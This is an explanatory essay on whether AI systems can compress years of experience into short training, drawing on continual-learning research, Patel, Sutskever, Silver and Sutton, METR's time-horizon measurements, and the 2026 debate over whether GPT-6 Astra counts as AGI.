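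Whether longer practice keeps extending what a model can solve matters more for learning time. The theorem-proving run is evidence that it can, because simpler problems helped the solver progress towards theorems on which it had earned no reward. For the last 300 theorems it proved, the solver had trained on more and more related problems as it got closer to a proof. A solver that was improving at everything would show the same pattern, so the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is stronger evidence. Neither result comes close to what AlphaZero achieved starting from random moves.

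### Why deployed models stop learning

All these systems stop learning when their training run ends. Companies mostly keep a language model's parameters fixed once it is in use. The model can use what is in its current input, including notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't turn experience into lasting skill the way an employee does.

One practical reason for this is that millions of people use the same parameters, so a change caused by one user's conversations would affect everyone, and each changed version would need new safety tests. Another is that ordinary work rarely comes with a stored answer to check against. If a client doesn't reply to a proposal, for example, it is hard to tell which paragraph was at fault.

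The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the first skill. A network stores many skills in the same parameters, and training on a new task changes them even when other skills depend on them. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This helps, but each new skill then takes more training, and a large model knows too much to rehearse all of it after every working day.

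A network can also lose its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on thousands of short tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of picture. In an early version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on one of the first tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The tasks hadn't become harder. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything, and some connections had grown so large that further training could hardly change them.

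Continual backpropagation is a training method that preserves a network's ability to learn new things. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output and regularly resets a very small fraction of the least useful units to fresh random values. New units are exempt from resets until they have had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks. However, the method doesn't guarantee that a network retains what it learned earlier, and the experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models.

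Developers may be able to avoid part of the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and improving its input. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and no retraining, which is encouraging. But the benchmark's games are short compared with the years a person may spend learning a job.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this gap will delay AGI considerably. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies pay for special training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that this training is a waste of effort if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

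Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has a hundred other small tasks like this one, and building a training set for each would take more work than it saves. He agrees that it makes sense to teach common tools once and copy the result, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace.

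Patel expects early versions of continual learning to appear soon and improve gradually, but he thinks human-level learning on the job will take another five to ten years. He expects AGI, which he describes as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, within the next decade or two.

The main reply is that companies only need to automate AI research, after which millions of copies of an automated researcher could work out the rest. Patel finds it very implausible that a system that can't learn like a child would discover how to, when people have been trying for most of a century. He adds that automating research wouldn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies that teach this seem to expect that models will keep learning poorly on the job.

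His point about PowerPoint is weak, because a company that expected to automate research in three years would still want something to sell until then. The first objection is stronger, but a system can find a good learning method without learning that way itself, as DeepMind's search for learning rules did in Atari games. But experiments on learning a job over several months would be much slower.

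A commenter on Patel's essay replies that automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research, without any special insight, so that it takes one to three years instead of the 5 to 15 it might otherwise take. This requires all of the research, including experiments as well as programming, to go about five times faster.

The same commenter suggests that a group of AI systems could learn quickly even if each one learns slowly. If models need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but 10,000 copies collect it at the same time and pool what they learn, the group would take about five weeks to learn a job that takes a person a year. The commenter accepts that some skills, such as winning wars, can't be learned by having many copies practise separately at the same time.

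## Whether general experience can be sped up

Ten thousand copies of a system could learn a year-long job in five weeks only if their separate experiences can be combined. This largely worked in games. AlphaZero played 5,000 years of chess in nine hours, nearly five million times faster than one person could have. OpenAI Five collected 250 years of Dota 2 experience a day, about 91,000 times real speed. A chess game can run as fast as the computer allows, but much of what a person learns in twenty years comes from things that a faster computer would not speed up, such as an illness, a court case or a friendship.

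### Three ways to compress experience

Faster processing shortens any experience whose pace the learner sets. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, whereas a person needs six or seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words. The learner also sets the pace in mathematics, programming and watching recorded video.

Processing speed doesn't help with events that take a fixed amount of time. Genewein and colleagues mention a thought experiment by Marcus Hutter about minds that live inside a computer. If the computer sped up, these minds might notice only that the outside world had slowed down. To a learner that thinks 80 times faster than a person, a one-day laboratory test would feel like an 80-day wait.

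An AI system could also learn less from faster input. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form compact ideas about the world. A machine with fast connections may not need such ideas, and so may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, but say they don't know whether this is enough.

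Copying an AI system lets it gain experience faster even where the world runs at normal speed. If 10,000 copies each talk to someone for an hour, together they have 10,000 hours of conversation, about as much as a person who talks for three hours a day has in nine years. This doesn't speed up experience that depends on knowing one person for a long time, because each copy has known someone for only an hour.

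Simulation also speeds up the learner's surroundings, but only where the simulator is accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues list weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems that may be too complex to simulate this way. Experiments on systems that can't be simulated accurately enough have to run in real time, even for a superintelligence. Building things in the physical world also takes time, and a large simulation can itself be slow.

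### A formula for the slow part

Suppose a learner needs E years of experience. Of these, S years must pass in real time and in sequence, and the rest can go k times faster. Then

training time = S + (E − S)/k.

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run step by step. Eighteen copies of an AI system can finish eighteen month-long experiments in one month if the experiments are independent, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take eighteen months however many copies there are.

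For an illustration, take E = 30 years, S = 1.5 years and k = 80. Thirty years is roughly the upbringing that Cotra and Byrnes assumed, and 80 is the rate behind Byrnes's 140-day estimate. The value of S is simply 5% of E. None of the three is a measurement. They give

1.5 + 28.5/80 ≈ 1.9 years.

The 28.5 years that can be compressed shrink to a little over four months. The other 18 months make up four fifths of the new total and would remain even with an infinitely fast computer. Doubling k would save about two months, and halving S would save almost nine.

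| Years that must pass in real time (S) | k = 10 | k = 80 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 4.5 months | 11 days |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 5.3 years | 5 years |

With E = 30 and k = 80, S makes up most of the total once it exceeds about four and a half months. More hardware could shorten the chess run so much because S was practically zero.

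The amount of experience needed also depends on the learner. A machine that needed a hundred times as much as a person would have E = 3,000, and with k = 80 its training would take 39 years. At OpenAI Five's rate of 91,000, training would again take about a year and a half. So a learner with poor sample efficiency can still finish quickly if its extra experience can be compressed. Sample efficiency matters most for experiments that must be run in sequence. If the machine also needed a hundred times as many month-long experiments of this kind, S would be 150 years, and no simulator or data centre would shorten it.

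### What has to happen in real time

A good deal of a human upbringing clearly doesn't belong in S. An 18-year-old has slept for more than seven years. Much of school is reading, listening and exercises, which a computer can do faster, and copies of an AI system can practise conversation with many people at once.

Learning from delayed consequences is harder to speed up. A manager may need a year to find out whether she hired the right person, and a doctor may need ten to see how a treatment turned out. People avoid much of this waiting by learning from other people's experience. A medical student can learn the course of a thirty-year illness from a textbook in an afternoon. A machine that can learn from such records needs a much smaller S than one that has to learn everything from its own experience.

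Records don't replace all first-hand experience, though. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because the observer may confuse signs with causes. Suppose doctors gave the strongest drug to the sickest patients, so hospital files show that patients on that drug died most often. A learner that only reads the files could conclude that the drug kills people. A learner that could assign the drug at random would find out whether it does, but would have to wait for the results.

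Earlier feedback could shorten S. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder explains that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a system working on a long task learns nothing until it has produced a solution and received a score. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model that recognises a dead end after a thousand steps of reasoning can learn from it immediately. Sutskever thinks people have an unusually robust value function. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they sense how badly they are driving without being told.

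Sutskever also says that anything a value function makes possible is possible without one, just more slowly. For a task whose outcome takes a year to appear, that could mean many years. But someone who has never seen a project fail may not recognise the early signs of failure, so a machine would have to learn its value function from records or from a few long experiences of its own, or have it built in, as he suspects evolution built emotions into humans.

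If records and a good value function are enough, S for ordinary adult competence could be weeks. If a system has to experience the consequences of its own decisions over several years, S is several years. Games can't settle which is true, because their consequences arrive within an hour.

### Whether copies can pool what they learn

The value of k also depends on how well copies can combine their experience. Byrnes took his rate from AlphaStar, whose agents played many matches at once. For a single upbringing, a rate of 80 could mean that one learner lives 80 times faster, which his argument about short connections in the brain would support. It could also mean that 80 learners each live for four and a half months at normal speed. They would have thirty years of experience in total, but eighty babies of that age don't together have the abilities of a thirty-year-old.

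Copies of a program have an advantage over babies because they can combine what they learn as they learn it. Each copy calculates from its latest experience how its parameters should change. The system averages these changes and applies the average to every copy, so they all start the next step with the same knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list these shared updates among the advantages of digital minds, since people can pass on what they know only through slow means such as speech and writing.

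Even with this kind of merging, a thousand copies would learn less than a thousand times as fast as one. Many lessons build on earlier ones, so copies that can't yet count won't learn algebra by all trying it at once. In OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments, eight times as much simultaneous experience made early learning only 2.5 times faster. If every further eightfold increase gave the same benefit, 10,000 copies would learn about 58 times faster than one. For a learner that needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, a one-year job would then take 17 years instead of five weeks. This is a crude extrapolation from the early training of one system, and the OpenAI team suspected that the benefit grows later in training, but it roughly indicates how much the five-week figure depends on perfect pooling.

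Copies that learn separately for months are harder to merge. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should learn to return the input unchanged. One copy may arrive at a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another at a = −2 and b = −0.5. Both are correct, but their average is a = 0 and b = 0, which returns zero for every input. Real networks have billions of parameters and many more ways to arrive at different solutions. Frequent averaging prevents this by keeping the copies similar, but then they have to stay connected and change together, which is awkward for systems working in thousands of different companies.

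Developers could instead collect the records of all the copies and train one model on them. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of replay as an advantage of software, along with the ability to train a specialist on many lifetimes of experience and then copy it as often as needed. Training on the combined records avoids the averaging problem but takes more computation, and the model would still have to keep its old skills. It would also learn partly from actions that other copies chose, so it could make the same mistake as the reader of the hospital files.

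### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Sutskever's picture of superintelligence relies on this kind of learning. He thinks the term AGI sets the wrong target, because people aren't AGIs by the usual definition. They lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning continually. He imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would know little at first and learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error on the job.

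Patel raised the idea of merging the instances in his interview with Sutskever. If copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and combined what they had learned, the result would be functionally superintelligent, even if the model never improved its own software. No person could match it, because people can't merge their minds.

Merging would add breadth much more easily than it would save time. If a thousand copies each learn a different job at human speed, and the slowest job takes five years to learn, the merged model will not be ready for five years. It would then have 5,000 years of experience or slightly less, and a range far beyond any human's. For a system that starts at the level of a capable fifteen-year-old, five years would still be remarkably fast.

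Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring rapid economic growth, but he wasn't sure how rapid, because the world is very large and its parts move at different speeds. He didn't explain how the merging would work. He expects companies to specialise instead, since each would use a great deal of computation and experience to excel at one thing and wouldn't want to repeat what a competitor had already learned. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could assign an instance to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was against it.

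He was more doubtful about using copies for research. He said a million copies of himself would have diminishing returns because research needs people who think differently from one another. That objection doesn't apply to the thousand jobs, where each copy has different experiences and doesn't need original ideas.

Sutskever said in November 2025 that it would take 5 to 20 years to get a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman as a result, which means late 2030 to 2045. He gave no basis for the range. He expects current methods to improve for a while and then peter out, and says nobody yet knows how to build such a system. He has ideas about how it might work, but wouldn't discuss them for competitive reasons. He also said neurons may perform more computation than people think, which would make the system harder to build.

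The estimate is therefore mostly about how long it will take to discover a method, and is little guide to how long the fifteen-year-old would need to grow up. It is an informed guess by someone who has an exceptional record in the field and who also heads a company that has raised $3 billion to look for that method.

### The "Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay from April 2025, predicts that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Richard Sutton, his doctoral supervisor, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Each has founded a company to build systems that learn for themselves.

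Turing Post summarises the essay's proposal in four parts. Agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of short, separate exchanges. They would use sensors and motors as well as text. Their rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from measured results in the environment, such as crop yield, rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. They could also reason in ways that people don't. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that the two men expect the data from such experience to eventually far outgrow the human data used to train today's systems.

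Their agents would also learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of their actions, and would keep adapting over months or years. In the formula, practice inside a world model belongs to the part that can be sped up, but checking the model against reality may not. Silver's and Sutton's companies seem to differ mainly in how much of the learning they expect to do inside the model and how much in the real world.

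### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of ...", as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he compares human data to fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that will run out, and self-learning to a renewable source. The article also says that the agents would learn by trial and error in simulations.

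If this works, k could be enormous, as it was in chess. But giving up human data also removes the easiest way to shorten S. A system that starts from nothing can't look up how an illness develops over thirty years. It would have to learn this from patients, or from a simulator that already models the illness accurately. Building such a simulator takes a lot of medical knowledge, so the system would still depend on human data. AlphaZero also started with some human data, the rules of chess, but those fit on a page.

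A system could perhaps learn how to learn in simulated worlds, then pick up facts about the real one from books and people, as Sutskever's fifteen-year-old would. Simulation would then have to teach only the skill of learning, so it wouldn't matter much if the simulated worlds were unrealistic. DeepMind's automatically discovered learning rule is a small step in that direction, since it worked on games outside its training set. Junhyuk Oh, who led that study, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

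Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026. In June, it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it had no product. By September, it appeared to have published no experimental results or timetable. Silver's record with games is the best evidence in the company's favour, but someone could supply an exact simulator for each of those games.

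### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 on the premise that no simulator will ever be good enough. They call this the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta, and Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) gives his definition, which is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can therefore hold only an approximation of the world. Since the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, the agent has to keep learning.

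Sutton called the industry's use of synthetic data (training data that models or simulators produce) "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*, he argues that nobody can generate data about what is in other people's minds, and that any simulation covers only a microscopic part of an infinitely complex world. He also argues that somebody has to decide which data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that self-learning was meant to replace.

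Small errors in a simulator can add up, which supports Sutton's view. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 100 steps will be entirely right only 37% of the time. But a simulator can teach a skill without covering the whole world. Airline pilots do much of their training in simulators that model little besides a cockpit, an aircraft and the weather, and OpenAI's robotic hand learned to turn a real block by practicing in simulation.

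The Next Web adds that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It also cites conflicting experiments on training models with model-written text. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when the generated text replaces human text, but not when developers add it to the existing human text. Both results concern text rather than simulated worlds, so they are only indirect evidence about Silver's plans.

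Sutton's own design, which he presented in *The Oak Architecture*, also uses a world model, but one that the agent keeps correcting as it goes along. The agent builds its abstractions in five steps. A household robot might

1. notice a useful feature of its surroundings, such as an open door;
2. set itself the task of bringing that feature about;
3. learn a way of doing it;
4. learn to predict where it will be afterwards and what it will have gained on the way;
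5. use that prediction in planning, so that "open the door" becomes a single step in a longer plan.

Every part of the system learns all the time, and each connection has its own step size, which controls how much a new experience can change that connection. The agent also learns the step sizes. A connection that supports a well-established skill could change slowly while a new one changes fast, which might reduce catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers that problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

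*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports an early result from Oak Lab on this part of the design. The lab compared its learning method, NetworkIDBD, with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network, on a stream of data that the system couldn't store or replay. The test is relevant to an agent that learns as it lives, but it is much narrower than an education.

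The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the company ultimately wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Learning in real time means that k is close to 1, apart from whatever the agent gains by planning in its own world model. A single agent that needed as much experience as a person would then take about as long as a person to develop. Oak Lab's approach can be fast only if its agent needs far less experience than a person, or if many agents pool what they learn.

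Low power consumption would make the second option affordable. A one-gigawatt data centre campus uses enough electricity to run 50 million agents at 20 watts each, ignoring cooling and other overheads. Together, they could gain 50 million years of real-world experience in one year, if there were enough robots, workplaces and willing people to provide it.

The Next Web reports that Oak Lab aims to build a system that can learn continually on 20 watts within five to ten years, or by roughly 2031 to 2036. It doesn't report how Sutton and Javed arrived at that timeline. Unless pooling experience works well, the system would then need more time to learn.

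## The record of general AI systems from 2019 to 2026

The most general AI systems so far started from pretraining on human data, not from the kind of experience that Silver and Sutton propose. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the arrival of AGI. By then, a child born in the month of GPT-2's release would have just started second grade.

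However, companies have mostly trained each new generation of systems from scratch, in weeks or months, so no single system learned throughout those seven and a half years.

### Months of training, years of development

DeepSeek's 55 days of pretraining are fairly typical. Large runs in 2024, such as Meta's for Llama 3, took up to about 90 days. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010 for notable models, and by 1.4 a year since 2020 for leading language models. It expects runs for leading language models to reach nine months around 2027, and argues that training for much longer than that would waste money.

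To see why, suppose a laboratory needs a model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but with worse chips and algorithms. If the computation it can effectively use grows by a factor of g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount of training proportional to

L × g^(−L),

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. At 3.8-fold yearly growth, the best length is nine months. At the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it's only about five. The calculation assumes that the laboratory can't upgrade its chips or methods during the run, so the real optimum may be somewhat longer.

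Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. So when runs stop getting longer, companies will need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

Most of the seven and a half years therefore went into raising money, building data centres and finding better methods. GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its input. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was much better at following instructions, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers then built more and more systems that could write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes for hours at a time.

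### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of this progress. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

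P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

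The table gives the main results. METR (2026) published the first four rows in January. The figures for the next three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file after a correction in March.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | – |
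| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | – |

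The March correction fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. It lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, from 320 minutes in January to about 294. Changes of this size are small compared with the growth in horizons from minutes to hours.

Since 2019, the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months. Projecting that trend back from Claude Opus 4.5 gives GPT-2 a horizon of roughly three seconds. METR's January figures show faster growth more recently, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

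The recent rate depends quite a lot on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. On the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

### What a twelve-hour horizon leaves out

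The tasks that AI systems complete reliably are much shorter than their headline time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, but only a 70-minute horizon at 80%. If the fitted curve held at very high success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

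METR says the trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons are very similar, but the latest models fit this less well. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon 1.4-fold. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance, but the 80% horizon is more relevant for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so Mythos Preview's result is only a lower bound. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, METR's page showed no update since 8 May, so the series had no figure for GPT-6 Astra.

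The people in METR's human comparison group had about five years of relevant experience on average but didn't know the particular project, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. Somebody who has worked on the same software for years might finish a "12-hour task" in an afternoon. The horizon is therefore weak evidence about the ability Patel considers missing, which is getting better at one job over months.

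Finally, the tasks are tidy, in that an automatic check can score them and the instructions contain what the worker needs. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

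### Attempts to give models an age

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. On that scale, the models would have covered about 13 years of human development in four calendar years. He expected another similar increase in effective compute by 2027, and thought it could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job.

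The comparison conveys how quickly the models improved, but Aschenbrenner based the ages on his impressions of what each model could do at its best. He had no test that both models and schoolchildren had taken.

Psychologists have some tests that children usually pass by a known age. In a false-belief test, a child hears about someone who sees a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. The child must predict that this person expects chocolate. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave language models 40 such tasks, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. But Tomer Ullman of Harvard found that small changes to the tasks could make GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, fail. When the bag was transparent, the model still predicted that the person would believe the label. It may have learned the usual form of the puzzle without working out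 what the person could see.

School examinations suggest a higher age but have similar problems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also got the highest mark on an Advanced Placement biology exam, but only 2 out of 5 in English literature. In mathematics contests, it scored 60 out of 150 on the paper for pupils up to twelfth grade, but only 30 out of 150 on the one for pupils up to tenth grade. METR later found that GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of three and a half minutes.

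AI systems have their lowest human age equivalents in vision. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. No model answered more than about a fifth of the block-counting questions correctly.

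The researchers gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, and all the children came from one school population, so the models' exact age equivalents aren't very reliable. Their low scores on the full test are stronger evidence.

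Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into something like verbal descriptions and lose the exact shapes. In one example, three winding lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person follows each line with their eyes, but Gemini described the routes in words, switched lines at a crossing and put two items in the wrong bins.

Later models scored much higher. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its own 2026 model, gives a score of 85.7% on BabyVision and lists four rival models between 81.2% and 90.5%. These models could run Python programs, which can enlarge part of an image or trace a line pixel by pixel, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, an estimate of AI's eyesight based on BabyVision would have risen from a toddler's level in January to nearly an adult's within the year.

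A single age describes children's abilities reasonably well because those abilities develop together. We can safely assume that a girl who can pass a bar exam can also follow a line across a page. We can't assume this of a model, because its abilities depend on what its training included and how its developers feed it information. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions in 30 subjects. Averaging a graduate's knowledge with a small child's eyesight might give an age of about 13, but no 13-year-old has that combination of abilities, so the number wouldn't help predict what the model can do.

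### How much of the progress was self-learning

Self-learning through practice contributed little to general AI systems up to GPT-4. The models learned from human text, and the later ones also learned from human ratings of their answers. Companies improved them mainly by using more computation and better algorithms. If training computation grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, computation contributed about three fifths of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. This calculation leaves out human text, although the models could not have been trained without it.

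Practice on checkable tasks became important with o1 and R1-Zero, at about the time METR's horizons started to grow faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Practice could plausibly have produced these improvements, since R1-Zero began checking its work during training.

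Between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5, an 89-day doubling time produced about four more doublings than the long-run rate would have. If practice caused all of this acceleration, it would account for a little under a third of the roughly 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This rough estimate could easily be wrong in either direction, because computation, software tools and METR's task collection also changed, and practice may have helped to sustain even the old rate. Nobody has trained otherwise identical leading models with and without practice, which would separate these causes.

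People still design most of that practice, but machines are taking over some of the supervision. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. The training run was also the company's largest, on more than 100,000 chips, so even a large improvement over earlier models wouldn't show how much the new supervision helped.

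### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). A program with one lucky product could pass this test and still be unable to do most of what people can do.

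OpenAI's claim about Astra on 3 September was more cautious, but not much more precise. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later associate AGI's arrival with Astra. He added, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web (2026). He also said that AGI had come in pieces instead of the single big moment he once expected. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler.

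OpenAI has used at least two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One, in its charter, is autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another is systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks in Information Age which humans the second definition means, and what the system must be smarter at. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while saying that it was "sort of" here.

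The ARC Prize Foundation was impressed by Astra but didn't call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels in the foundation's unfamiliar games. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. When the foundation released the games, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

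Three days after Astra's release, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, so Huang is not a neutral judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

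Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" in an early post, which gleem quotes in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated by the model's use of explicit symbols to represent how a game works, an approach he had long recommended.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of changing his standard. He helped develop the 2025 definition based on a well-educated adult, but he now points to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but evidence that Astra meets the 2025 definition is still missing.

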